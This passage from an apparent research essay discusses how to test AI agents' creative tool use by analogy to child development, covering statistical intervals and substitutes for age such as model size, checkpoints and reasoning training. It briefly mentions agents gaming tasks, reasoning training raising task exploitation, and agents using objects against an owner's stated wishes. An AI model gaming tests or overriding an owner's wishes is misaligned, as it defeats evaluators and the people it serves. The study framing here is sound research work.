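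A rate of 5% also rests on only 10 tasks out of 200. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow in small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, compared with 2.0% to 8.0% from the usual formula. The ratio between the two conditions' rates is even less certain. If the conditions use separate sets of tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.38, so the request might have prevented 90% of the uses or only a little over 60%.

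The result would also apply only to this kind of request. An agent that respects a polite note about a cloth may behave differently under pressure to pass tests, as the gaming rates in Thaman's harder tasks suggest. The tester could vary the stakes and how plainly the note states the owner's wishes, and measure how quickly unwanted use rises.

### What could stand in for age

Older children invent more tools, but from about age 6, being shown an object's usual use starts to make it harder for them to find a new one. A researcher might want to test AI models for either trend, but models don't have an age in the sense that children do.

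*Model size* is the easiest substitute for age, because developers often release several sizes at once, and Qian and colleagues have already compared CreativityBench scores by size. But unlike a child tested at two ages, a small and a large model are trained separately, and the larger one may also have memorised more of its training data. Larger models could therefore score higher because they reason better or because they recall more. Recall would be the more likely explanation if the gap in scores between familiar and invented objects grew with size.

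Testing *training checkpoints*, saved copies of one model at different stages of its training, comes closer to following a child over time. It can also show when exposure starts to matter. In Spiesberger and colleagues' realistic experiment, Olmo 3 showed no benefit from the duplicates on unseen problems after five passes through the training data, but an 11-point advantage after ten. However, early checkpoints often can't follow instructions. They would fail with the ready-made pole too, so we couldn't learn anything from their failure with the velm, much as we can't from a baby's failure at the hook task.

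*Reasoning training* allows a before-and-after comparison like the one Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used to study gaming. It may be the most useful substitute for growing up when studying how an agent plans and tries alternatives, though it is more like schooling in mathematics and programming. Because reasoning training can also make models more likely to exploit their tasks, the comparison should include both the permitted and the forbidden version of the velm task.

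Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, recommends comparing several sizes and versions of a model, and base models with those that had further training. This is good advice, but it makes the number of models the sample size. *GYROval* warns that comparisons across 11 to 20 models can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%. Models from one company also share data and methods, so they may not be fully independent samples.

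The analogy fails in deeper ways too. As children get older, their bodies, brains, self-control and experience all change together, and they first meet most things in a roughly similar order. A model's developers choose its size, how much text it is trained on and the order of that text. This is partly an advantage for experimenters, because they can train a small model on more text or a large one on less, whereas they can't give a 4-year-old the experience of a 10-year-old without changing anything else.

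*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments and measured how well their answers matched people's. Larger and newer models matched better, but the match improved much more slowly than the same models' performance in mathematics and programming, so greater capability alone does not make a model more human. On the written experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one half of the human participants was used to predict the other half.

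These experiments mostly measured adults' common-sense judgements, so they don't show whether models pass through anything like childhood. If larger models were better with velms but their performance dropped more after seeing one in a cupboard, the pattern would look like German and Defeyter's results with the box. To argue that the causes are alike, a researcher would have to change one suspected cause at a time, for example by training two identical models on texts that differ only in how often they state what objects are for.
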